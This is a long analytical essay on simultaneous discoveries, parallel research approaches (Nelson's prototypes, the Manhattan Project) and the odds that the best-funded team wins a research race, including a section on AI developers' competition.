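Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, introduced what he describes as the first systematic and automated way to list simultaneous discoveries. When two papers report the same finding, scientists tend to cite them together inside the same pair of brackets. A program that looks for pairs repeatedly cited this way found 10,927 of them in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The paired papers have similar wording and dates, and journals often printed them back to back.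 They are only a tiny fraction of PubMed's 29.3 million papers, but the method can't measure how often simultaneous discoveries happen, because it ignores any paper with fewer than five citations and needs the full text of at least three other papers that cite both members of a pair.

The results of the newest automated searches need careful checking. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a program that represents each paper by the later work that builds on it, then looks for papers with nearly identical representations. Its developers checked 80 of the papers it picked out and judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries. But in 30 of those, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. Other people had independently matched the remaining 34, fewer than half of the 80.

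Important discoveries are duplicated more often. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, and papers on other proteins received 17. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many deposits as the typical group. Teams could tell beforehand which proteins were likely to be important, and many chose the same ones. This would also explain the long tail in Merton's table.

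Clancy calculates that if a typical idea has a constant 2–3% chance each year of occurring to someone else, and its discoverer gives up on it, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will have found it twenty years later. For an important idea with a 10% chance each year, that falls to 12%. These are rough guesses, since the real chance may rise as knowledge builds up or fall as people lose interest.

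Political isolation provides a partial test of the claim that every discovery would eventually be made by several people independently, because it stops people from hearing that someone has beaten them. During the First World War, scientists on each side received the other side's journals more than a year late, and the topics of their papers became less similar. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely touched. After the barriers came down, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and that he had put to everyone in America who might know the answer. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim. It fits better with the view that problems many people work on get solved several times, while less popular ones may go unsolved for decades.

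Importance has to be visible in advance to draw a crowd, though, and in 1930 penicillin's was not.

### A current case, and how close the runner-up is

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government. They also said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to new cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

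The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. This may be a multiple in the strict sense or two different discoveries in the same area, and outsiders cannot tell which company was ahead or by how much. The companies are also not entirely independent of each other. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) mentions, and researchers at both read the same literature.

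One of the companies' arguments resembles Ogburn and Thomas's. Quoting the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the companies said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two successes within months of each other are some evidence for this. But both came from developers with some of the strongest models in the world, so they are better evidence of how close those two developers are to each other than of how soon a weaker rival would succeed.

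In fields where several people often make the same discovery independently, the winner has usually beaten someone by a small margin, so a broken instrument or a slow reviewer could have reversed the order. Freud lost the discovery of local anaesthesia to Koller partly because he wanted to see his fiancée, which had nothing to do with who was the better scientist. In structural biology, teams that finish second mostly still publish, and their papers get only about 20% fewer citations than the winners' papers.

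When two universities make the same discovery, one can end up ahead because of its location, as well as by being first. Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, used simultaneous discoveries to compare what happened to the same finding at different universities. Company inventors tended to overlook versions from outside the main centres of commercial research in that field. A history based on patents would therefore make the university in such a centre look better, even though both had found the same thing.

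A team has to be very good to be in a close race for an important result. Bell and Gray were both far ahead of nearly everyone else interested in telephones. But one win is poor evidence that the winner was better than the runner-up, and a runner-up who was beaten to the result may have left no trace. A win with no rival close behind, like Leiden's, is much better evidence.

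## Running several approaches at once

The Leiden laboratory could have tested cold metals one at a time without hurrying. A team with rivals, or a war to win, may not have time for that. It can try several approaches at once instead, knowing that it will waste money on the ones that fail. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what the approaches cost and partly on whether they are likely to fail for the same reason.

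### The chance that at least one works

Suppose a team tries n approaches to a problem and each has a chance p of working. Suppose also that they are independent, so the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. Each approach fails with chance 1 − p. The chances of independent events multiply, so all n fail with chance (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

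If each approach has an independent 10% chance of working, ten approaches give a 65% chance of at least one success. The first approach adds 10 percentage points but the tenth adds less than 4, because by then one of the others has probably worked. It takes twenty-two approaches to reach 90%.

In practice, approaches to the same problem often share assumptions. Suppose ten approaches all rest on one premise that has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each approach independently has a 20% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none of them can work. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, so assessing them one at a time would not reveal the shared risk. But the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%, and adding more approaches that rest on the same premise cannot raise it above 50%.

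A team in this position should look for variety, even if that means trying weaker approaches. An eleventh approach based on the same premise adds about 1 point, while an unrelated one adds nearly 3, even if its own chance of working is only 5%. Similarly, an AI model gains little from attempting a problem hundreds of times if it makes the same mistake each time.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The formula leaves out money and time. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, studied both in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). In 1961 he published an example about a new fighter aircraft.

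The Air Force has several designs on paper and doesn't know which are good. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which the Air Force knows whether the design is good. A design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. It has a 60% chance of being poor, in which case it will still work in the end but needs another $100 million and 50 months.

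With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90 million dollars, and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months.

With two prototypes at once, the Air Force has to develop a poor design only if both are poor, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost becomes 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, and the expected time 20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8 months. This is faster and cheaper than building one prototype. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in later development. A third would cost another $10 million and save only $7.2 million more, but it would also save time. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to finish a month sooner, which makes three the best number.

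In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist F. M. Scherer (2011) points out that Nelson's example compared building one prototype with building several at once, but never considered building them one after another. The Air Force could test one design, scrap it if it was poor and then try another, up to a limit of three. On average it would build about two prototypes at a total cost of $80.4 million, less than any of Nelson's plans. But each failure would take 20 months to discover, so the average time would rise to 65.7 months.

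| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to three, in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building up to three prototypes one after another saves $7.6 million compared with building two at once, but takes about 15 months longer. It is the better choice only if a month is worth less than about $500,000. At Nelson's figure of $1 million a month, building three at once is still the best choice.

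### When parallel work pays

Scherer thinks the loss from each month of delay depends on the size of a project's benefits, rather than being fixed. A finished project produces benefits year after year, and a late one misses those it would have produced in the meantime. So the larger the benefits, the more approaches a team should run at once. A university laboratory with a modest problem can reasonably try one idea after another.

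Early tests also need to be cheap compared with the work that follows. In Nelson's example, a second prototype would not save enough money to cover its cost if prototypes cost more than $12 million each. In his 1959 memorandum, he recommends parallel work when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, is very unsure which design is best and can build prototypes for a small fraction of the whole system's cost.

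Low odds for each approach usually also strengthen the case for running several at once, since a method that works nine times out of ten hardly needs a backup. Scherer calculated the most profitable plan when each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If the team has to run all its trials in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If it can spread them over four years and stop when one works, it should be ready to run as many as 264, which raises the chance of success to 93%. Spreading the trials over two years was much more profitable than running them all in one, but a third or fourth year added little. When a success brought in only $7,500 a year, no plan made a profit, so low odds are a reason to try many approaches only if the payoff is big enough.

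These calculations assume that a team learns nothing from its failures. If each failure helps the team choose its next trial, the team should run more of its trials one after another. Parallel work makes more sense if teams working at the same time can help one another.

Scherer also considered projects in which several approaches may succeed but a few successes are worth far more than the rest. This is normal for inventions. In the samples he cites, the most profitable tenth accounted for between 48% and 93% of all profits. He compared research to throwing darts at a board with 100 cells, each with its own payoff. The best cell on a board was worth about $335,000 on average, while the mean across all cells was $7,032. A second dart in the same cell earned nothing.

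At $4,000 a dart, a player with perfect aim would throw about 29 darts, because the other cells aren't worth the cost. Scherer's simulated players hit cells at random, and at that price they did best with 100 darts, the most he allowed. They needed many darts because nobody knew where the big payoffs were. When darts cost more, Scherer estimated that the best number fell to between 15 and 40.

Scherer's results for expensive darts are shaky, even though he averaged over 40 boards. He reports a profit of about $80,000 from 20 darts at $8,000 each, but a random dart that costs $8,000 and earns $7,032 on average should lose money. Scherer acknowledges that the 20-dart games were lucky. His exact numbers are less reliable than the general lesson that one should run many trials when they are cheap.

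### Several routes to a bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of parallel work. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which physicists had to make in a nuclear reactor. There were three main ways to separate uranium-235. Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes, a centrifuge spins the gas, and electromagnetic separation uses magnets to sort charged atoms by weight.

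In May 1942 James Conant, the chemist who oversaw the scientific side of the Manhattan Project, wrote that five methods looked equally promising. He expected some of them to run into unforeseen delays of six months or a year, so dropping any at that point might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (letter quoted in Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). The committee that met later that month counted four methods, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, probably because Conant counted graphite and heavy-water piles separately.

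The experts' earlier rankings gave him good reason to worry. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, a British committee had backed gaseous diffusion alone in July 1941 and dismissed the centrifuge, the electromagnetic method and plutonium. In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that the centrifuge and diffusion both seemed "definitely adequate", and in December, according to Scherer, the two were still considered the best. The Americans had earlier ruled out large-scale electromagnetic separation because existing machines handled less than a millionth of a gram an hour.

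Over the next year this order reversed. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, improved the electromagnetic method so quickly that by autumn 1942 the scientific committee was tempted to back it alone, and Conant had to talk them out of it. Meanwhile the gaseous diffusion group could not make a satisfactory barrier. The centrifuge did worst. Vibration kept breaking Westinghouse's test models, and a full plant would have needed tens of thousands of machines. Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse" in October, and the Military Policy Committee, which ran the project, cancelled it on 12 November.

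Two days later the scientists gave gaseous diffusion a lower priority than the pile or the electromagnetic plant. But within about a month a committee of industrial engineers judged that diffusion had the best overall chance of success, according to the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). The committee doubted that the electromagnetic method was practical unless its output per unit rose about fivefold. In June the project's leaders had hoped to narrow four methods to one or two within six months. By December they still had three and did not think it safe to drop another.

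The conditions for parallel work were nearly ideal. Conant feared that Germany was as much as a year ahead and thought a three-month delay might be fatal. He also reasoned that if several methods were likely to work, the Germans would probably find one too. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, President Roosevelt approved work on all four methods and asked only whether there was enough money. General Leslie Groves, who took charge that September, thought time mattered more than money and that the project should build both a good method and a promising one.

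Funding several approaches did not protect against a wrong assumption that they all shared. Every way of separating uranium-235 would have been useless if the material did not explode. The physicists put the chance that it would at 95% or better, but nobody could be more certain without about 13 kilograms of it. When Groves asked in October 1942 how accurate their estimate of the amount needed for a bomb was, they told him it was correct within a factor of ten, and he compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

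By spring 1944 the project was in trouble with both uranium and plutonium. The simplest bomb design, which fired one piece of material at another like a gun, suited uranium, but neither of the two remaining separation methods was producing enough enriched uranium. The design would not work with plutonium, because the first plutonium from a reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples and would go off too early and fizzle.

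Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had kept a small group working on another design, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. He reorganised the laboratory around it in two weeks. He also suggested enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, which uses differences in temperature. The project had passed over this method early on, but Groves now gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant. By 1945 thermal diffusion was enriching uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki.

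Lenfle points out that the Manhattan Project succeeded in its later part by moving people between approaches, adding one and joining three together, rather than by backing several and keeping the fastest, as parallel work is commonly described. He adds that the three processes were unusually easy to combine, because each one took in uranium and turned out richer uranium. The crisis of 1944 is strong evidence that a narrower programme would have been riskier, since the leaders would have had no bomb in 1945 if they had relied only on a gun-type plutonium bomb.

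### Why competitors choose similar projects

The Manhattan Project had one owner, whereas most research problems attract separate competitors. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that these competitors usually choose approaches that are too similar.

In their basic model, two teams each choose a project, and the more similar the projects are, the more likely the teams are to succeed or fail together. Unusual projects cost more. Society wants the best result, whoever gets it, but the winner takes the whole reward. If one team chooses a project less like its rival's, one team is more likely to succeed where the other fails. That is good for society, but some of the benefit goes to the rival, so each team has too little reason to choose a different project.

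Suppose two teams are working on the same problem. A popular approach has a 50% chance of working, and an unusual one has an independent 30% chance. If both teams succeed, each is equally likely to be first. When both take the popular approach, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of a solution is 50% and each team wins 25% of the time. If one team switches to the unusual approach, the chance of a solution rises to 65%. But the team that switched now wins only 22.5% of the time, while its rival wins 42.5%, so neither team has an incentive to switch.

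But the team would gain by switching if the unusual approach worked 40% of the time, since it would then win 30% of the time. Competition therefore doesn't push every team onto the same approach, but it leaves their approaches more alike than they should be. This may be one reason why several people so often make the same discovery in popular fields. Dasgupta and Maskin call the conclusion tentative. They assume two similar teams, and they mention that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, in which case one team's success means that a team on another path has failed.

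They also find that competitors tend to spend too much and often take too much risk, so they leave open whether competition produces too much research overall. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses another model and reaches a similar view, that some duplication is justified because it makes success more likely, but competing firms may duplicate too much. Ten competitors with similar projects may give society a chance of success closer to the 45% for approaches that share a premise than to the 65% for independent ones.

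### Can the richest organisation buy the whole range?

People sometimes treat the value of independent approaches as an argument for small teams. It is really an argument for having many approaches, and a rich organisation can buy them all. If each has a 10% chance, an organisation that runs twenty-two of them has a 90% chance of success, while a team that can afford only one has 10%. (Its chance of winning a race also depends on what its rivals are running.)

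A single owner also benefits whichever of its teams succeeds, so it has good reason to pay one of them to try something unusual. It can move people and materials between approaches too, as Groves and Oppenheimer did in 1944. Three competing companies would have had to negotiate before one could feed its uranium into another's plant.

It is less clear whether rich organisations use these advantages. Scherer says there is no systematic evidence on how common parallel work is, although he suspects the famous cases are fairly typical. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for his lamp filaments. DuPont made 81 compounds in 1934 in the search that led to nylon, and took five further. But these are successes that people remember, and most of the trials were cheap. Deciding to run several expensive approaches at once is much harder.

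Managers of large projects seem to dislike running several approaches at once. Lenfle found that the idea disappeared from the literature on project management in the late 1960s. He and Christoph Loch, in a paper quoted by Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), write that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the Manhattan Project worked, because their profession prefers to plan and control work in phases. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) contrasts the Manhattan Project's exploration of several solutions at once with the American Polaris submarine missile programme's focus on controlling the design process. Almost sixty years after Nelson's memorandum, RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* (Drezner and Simpson,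 2017) still lists the conditions that make parallel development appropriate as a subject for future research.

An organisation that funds ten projects may not get ten independent chances. Scherer warns that one organisation may favour certain broad technical approaches, so that its projects explore the same possibilities. If one research director chooses all ten, they may share that director's mistakes. The Manhattan Project avoided this partly because Conant resisted his own committee. One of his reasons, he admitted to his superior, Vannevar Bush, was that scientists whose methods he rejected might take their complaints to the public.

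So a poorer team has its best chance with an approach that the rich organisation has dropped or never tried. The Manhattan Project, for example, dropped the centrifuge. Its pilot plant ran successfully and separated uranium about as well as theory predicted, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, but the project shut it down. The centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries that wanted enriched uranium.

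## The chance that the best-funded team finishes first

An organisation that can afford twenty-two independent approaches will probably solve its problem, but a rival may solve it first. Its chance of being first depends on how quickly it is likely to succeed compared with all its rivals combined.

### When one success is enough

Suppose a problem needs a single lucky success, such as finding the right mould or metal. Each team has a success rate, meaning its chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that it has not yet succeeded. Assume for now that these rates stay constant, that one team's luck does not affect another's, and that no team copies a rival or joins late.

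Now suppose a leader has four times the resources of each of eight rivals, and success rates are proportional to resources. The leader's rate is 4% a month and each rival's is 1%. In any given minute, the leader is four times as likely to succeed as a particular rival. Two teams almost never succeed in the same minute, so the chance that some team succeeds is twelve times that rival's. If a team does succeed in that minute, there are therefore 4 chances in 12 that it is the leader. The rates don't change, so the same is true of every minute, and the leader's chance of being first is 33%.

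In general, if n teams have success rates r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, the chance that team i finishes first is

rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Economists call this formula the Tullock contest success function and use it for many kinds of contests. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) explains that patent races with random arrival times lead to it.

The leader in the example is more likely to finish first than any single rival, since each rival has only an 8% chance, but it will probably lose to one of them.

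Extra money may also raise the success rate less than proportionally. If the rate grows with the square root of resources, a team with four times the resources of each rival is only twice as fast, and its chance of finishing first falls to 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. To have an even chance, the leader must be as fast as its eight rivals combined. That takes eight times the resources of each rival if returns are proportional, and sixty-four times if they follow the square root. The leader's chance therefore depends heavily on the returns to funding, and measured returns differ between fields.

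The example also shows that a discovery can be easier to predict than who will make it. The nine teams have a combined success rate of 12% a month, so the first success takes a little over eight months on average and has a 94% chance of coming within two years. The leader, however, has only a one-in-three chance of succeeding first.

The formula also gives the chances for later places if we remove the winner and apply it again to the remaining teams, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* does for a race of three. The best-funded team has a 24% chance of coming second, so, counting its chance of winning, it will probably finish in the first two.

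Some races have a deadline, after which success is worth nothing. A team's chance of winning in time is its chance from the race formula multiplied by the chance that any team succeeds in time. If the nine teams had only six months, there would be a 51% chance that at least one succeeded, and the leader would win 17% of the time. The most likely single outcome, at 49%, would be that nobody won.

### When success takes many steps

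Many projects require a series of steps rather than a single lucky moment, which helps the faster team. The Oxford team, for example, had to measure penicillin before purifying it, and purify it before using it to cure a mouse.

Suppose one team is twice as fast as another, and that however long a team has worked on a step, its chance of finishing in the next day stays the same. Whichever step each team has reached, the faster one has a 2/3 chance of being the next to finish a step. A ten-step race is therefore like a game in which the faster team has a 2/3 chance of winning each point and the first to ten points wins. Pascal and Fermat worked out how to calculate such odds in 1654, for gamblers who had to stop a game early.

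The faster team wins a two-step race if it takes the first two points, which has a chance of 4/9, or if the teams split those points and it takes the third, which has a chance of 8/27. Its total chance is 20/27, or 74%, up from 67% in a one-step race. The table extends this to longer races and adds a race in which the same team faces eight rivals, each half as fast. A team would be twice as fast as each rival if it had four times the resources and speed grew with the square root of resources.

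| Steps needed | Chance of winning against one rival | Chance of winning against eight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 74% | 28% |
| 5 | 86% | 48% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 70% |

The faster team is more likely to win a race with more steps because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Suppose the faster team takes one month per step on average and its rival takes two. The time a single step takes is very unpredictable, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) as large as the average itself. In a one-step race, the faster team is ahead by one month on average, but the standard deviation of the gap is 2.2 months. Over ten steps, the average gap grows tenfold, to ten months, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 7.1 months. The slower team therefore wins much less often.

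Against eight rivals, the leader's chance of winning rises from 20% to 70% without any change in its budget. If returns were proportional, so that it was four times as fast as each rival, it would win about 99% of ten-step races. Predicting the winner therefore depends on how many steps remain, as well as who has the most money. A slow team can also be the favourite if it is far enough ahead. A team half as fast as its only rival will win 80% of the time if it needs one more step and the rival needs four.

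The extra steps average out luck, but not a forecaster's uncertainty about which team is faster. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that team A is twice as fast as team B and a 30% chance that B is twice as fast as A. The forecaster should give A a 57% chance of winning a one-step race and a 67% chance of winning a ten-step race. A's chance can't exceed 70%, however many steps there are.

### March on reliable and unreliable teams

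Some competitions reward the best result instead of the earliest one. James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, treated each organisation's performance as a random draw from a bell curve with its own average and variability. He then asked how likely one organisation was to beat all of N others that shared the same average and variability. If it shares them too, its chance is 1/(N + 1).

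Against one rival, an organisation with a higher average performance is the favourite, however variable its results are. More variability brings the odds closer to even but can't reverse them. With more rivals, variability becomes an advantage, and March found by simulation that it can make up for a lower average. As the number of rivals grows without limit, the average stops mattering.

Two hypothetical teams compete separately against ordinary rivals. The reliable team's average is half a standard deviation above its rivals', and its results vary half as much as theirs. The variable team has the same average as its rivals, but its results vary one and a half times as much.

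| Number of rivals | Ordinary team | Reliable team | Variable team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.06% | 5% |

The reliable team is better than its rivals on average, but against ten of them it is slightly less likely to win than an ordinary team would be. The best of ten ordinary results is usually about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The variable team reaches that level about one time in six, and the reliable team about one time in forty-four.

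March applied this to knowledge. Training, standard methods and careful analysis usually raise average performance and make it more predictable. This does no harm if they remove only the bad results, but if they also make exceptionally good results rarer, they can reduce an organisation's chance of being the best. He thought that more data and more detailed analysis often improve the reliability of decisions faster than their quality. As an example of useful ignorance, he cited the scientist Michael Polanyi, who said he would never have conceived one of his theories if he had known more about what was happening in physics, including the "powerful, false objections" to his ideas. This is one scientist's memory of an idea that worked out, and ignorance must have led many others to waste years on ideas that did not.

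March also argued that several independent projects may beat a single coordinated one, even if the coordinated one does better on average. Suppose a rich company faces ten ordinary rivals and can pay for four independent teams, each as good as a rival. Each of the fourteen teams is equally likely to win, so the company's chance is 4/14, or 29%. If it combines the four into one project that is half a standard deviation better on average than a rival and just as variable, its chance is 19%. The combined project would have to be almost 0.9 standard deviations better to match the four separate teams.

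In this example, the company gains because it can keep the best of four results, which is different from variability. The four teams would also do better against a single rival, winning 80% of the time compared with 64% for the combined project. The calculation assumes that a quarter of the money buys a team as good as a rival's. If a project needs one large machine that the company can't divide, four small teams may all be useless.

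The reliable and variable teams could not choose how predictable they were, but March pointed out that organisations often can. Organisations with low average performance may take bigger risks to improve their chance of coming first, and this may force more capable competitors to take bigger risks too. *Distributional Competition* (2026) applies a similar idea to patent races, in which each firm chooses how likely it is to make the breakthrough at each possible time, or never to make it. A poorer team that cannot be faster on average can still choose to be less predictable.

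### How rivals affect one another's budgets

The race formula takes every team's success rate as given, but teams decide how much to spend partly in response to their rivals. Economists began to model this in the late 1970s.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race among identical firms. Each firm pays a lump sum at the start, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A larger sum buys a higher success rate, though the returns eventually diminish. When more firms compete, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying.

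In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) changed Loury's model so that firms also pay running costs until one of them succeeds. This reverses Loury's first result, so each firm spends more when it has more rivals. A firm with no rivals can save money by going slowly because it will get the prize eventually, but a firm with many rivals has to hurry.

The difference is large if success rates grow with the square root of spending and interest is too small to matter. In that case, each firm in Loury's version pays 12.5% of the value of the prize in a race of two and 4.9% in a race of nine, yet the first success comes almost three times as soon with nine firms. In Lee and Wilde's version, if the up-front payment is negligible, each firm spends about twice as much per month in a race of nine as in a race of two.

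All the firms in these models are identical, so each is equally likely to win, and the models don't directly cover a race between a rich firm and poorer ones. But Loury's equations also show that when its rivals speed up, a firm should spend more if its own success rate is higher than their combined rate plus the interest rate, and less otherwise. So when a leader increases its budget, smaller firms that paid up front would cut theirs, which would increase the leader's advantage. If they were paying as they went, they might instead match the increase. A forecast based on this year's budgets can therefore understate or overstate the leader's advantage.

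In both versions, each firm spends more than is best for society, as Dasgupta and Maskin also found. One reason is that a firm counts the whole prize as its gain, while society gains only by getting the result sooner than the next firm would have produced it, a difference that *Distributional Competition* also emphasises.

Evidence on how firms respond to their rivals' spending is mixed. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson used internal data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies. After allowing for how promising each research area was, they found that one company's spending was only weakly related to another's, which doesn't look much like a race in which every firm reacts to the others.

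Makers of computer disk drives behaved more like the models. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as the economist Jennifer Reinganum's theory predicted. A market leader has a reason to wait, because a new drive will take sales from its existing ones, but also a reason to hurry, because a rival may get there first. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, observed that established firms in the same industry innovated more slowly than new ones, and set out to measure these incentives. The maturity of each generation of drives seems to have mattered too. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers drives from 1977 to 1997, reports that small firms sold their innovations themselves when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one. In mature generations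 they licensed their innovations instead, and the leaders stayed ahead.

*Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether trailing AI companies would innovate more, as trailing disk drive makers did. The maker of the densest drive could quickly take customers from its competitors, so the answer depends partly on whether the best AI model brings a similar reward.

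### Testing the assumptions

The race formula assumes constant success rates, an assumption that can be roughly tested on mathematical conjectures. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Asya Bergal analyzed how long conjectures listed on Wikipedia had remained open, including those still unsolved in 2020. The results closely fit a constant rate of about 0.6% a year, at which half of the open conjectures are solved every 117 years.

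This evidence is weaker than it seems. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that there are few data points for the conjectures that stayed open longest. If some conjectures are much harder than others, the easy ones should be solved first and the rate of solution should fall over time, while the growing number of mathematicians should raise it. These two effects may have cancelled out.

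The rate is certainly not constant now. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the summer of 2025 as an inflection point in what AI could do in mathematics. AI models working with varying degrees of autonomy solved more than half of a later set of problems called First Proof. A half-life of 117 years is therefore of little use for predicting how long a conjecture that is open today will stay open.

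But the formula still works when the rates change, as long as the ratios between them stay the same. If a new tool makes all nine teams three times as fast, the race will end sooner and the leader will still have a 33% chance. If only the eight rivals got the tool, the leader's chance would fall to 4/28, or 14%.

Teams' luck is also rarely independent. If all nine teams rely on the same premise, nobody wins if it is wrong, and the leader's chance of winning is unchanged if it is right. But the leader's odds fall relative to its rivals' when it alone depends on a doubtful premise. If there is a 50% chance that its approach can't work at all, its chance of winning falls from 33% to 17%, and most of the difference goes to its rivals.

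Copying hurts a leader most in a long race. Suppose that in a ten-step race, everyone can use each step as soon as one team completes it. All the teams then start the last step together, and that step alone decides who wins. For a team twice as fast as its only rival, the chance of finishing first drops from 93.5% to 67%, and against eight such rivals it drops from 70% to 20%. In practice, a leader keeps some of its advantage if its rivals need months to reproduce each result. A team that wants to stay ahead gains from secrecy and from steps that are hard to repeat, even if science as a whole loses.

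New teams also enter races, and each one lowers the leader's chance of finishing first. If four more rivals like the first eight joined at the start, the leader's chance would fall from 33% to 25%. In a one-step race, joining late is less of a handicap than people expect. If the leader had the field to itself for a year, it would have a 38% chance of finishing before anyone else started. But if it was still searching after the year, that work would not improve its chance from then on, which would again be 33% against the eight newcomers. Its overall chance would be 59%. In a race of many steps, a year's head start would be worth much more, because the leader would keep the steps it had completed.

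The first team to finish may not win commercially. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a market in which a head start improves an AI developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, for example because customers can switch to a later model. The chance depends on how many months ahead the developer is and how strongly the market rewards being early. The first to arrive is nearly certain to win only when that reward is very strong.

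### What favours each side

The best-funded team has the better chance when:

- it has more resources than all its rivals combined, or close to it, and extra money still buys extra speed;
- the problem needs many steps in sequence and rivals can't see or repeat the early ones;
- it has a head start that consists of completed steps;
- it spreads its money over several independent approaches and can keep the best result.

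The field has the better chance when:

- one lucky success would solve the problem;
- there are many rivals, and new ones can enter cheaply;
- returns to money diminish quickly;
- results spread fast enough for everyone to start the last step together;
- the leader depends on one premise that its rivals don't share, or has made its work so uniform that it seldom produces anything exceptional.

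## What money and team size buy in research

Nobody can observe a team's success rate directly, so a forecaster using the race formula has to estimate it from things like budgets and staff numbers. To do that, the forecaster needs to know how research output grows with resources. A team with four times the money might be four times as fast, twice as fast (as in the square-root example) or hardly faster at all.

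### Grants and what came of them

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 university researchers in Canada who won grants in 2002 from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, which pays for most basic science there. They added up each person's money from the council over four years and compared it with what the person published at about the same time. They assumed that

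output = a × funding^b

If b is 1, twice the money goes with twice the output. If b is 0.5, output grows with the square root of funding. If b is above 1, large grants produce more per dollar than small ones. The table shows the estimates of b.

| Measure of output, 2003–2006 | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
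| Citations to the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Only one estimate is above 1, and it is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Seven are clearly below 1. The bottom row is the closest to a count of breakthroughs and has the lowest estimates. Researchers with twice the money had only about 16–35% more very highly cited papers. Grant size explained 3–28% of the differences between researchers, depending on the field and measure.

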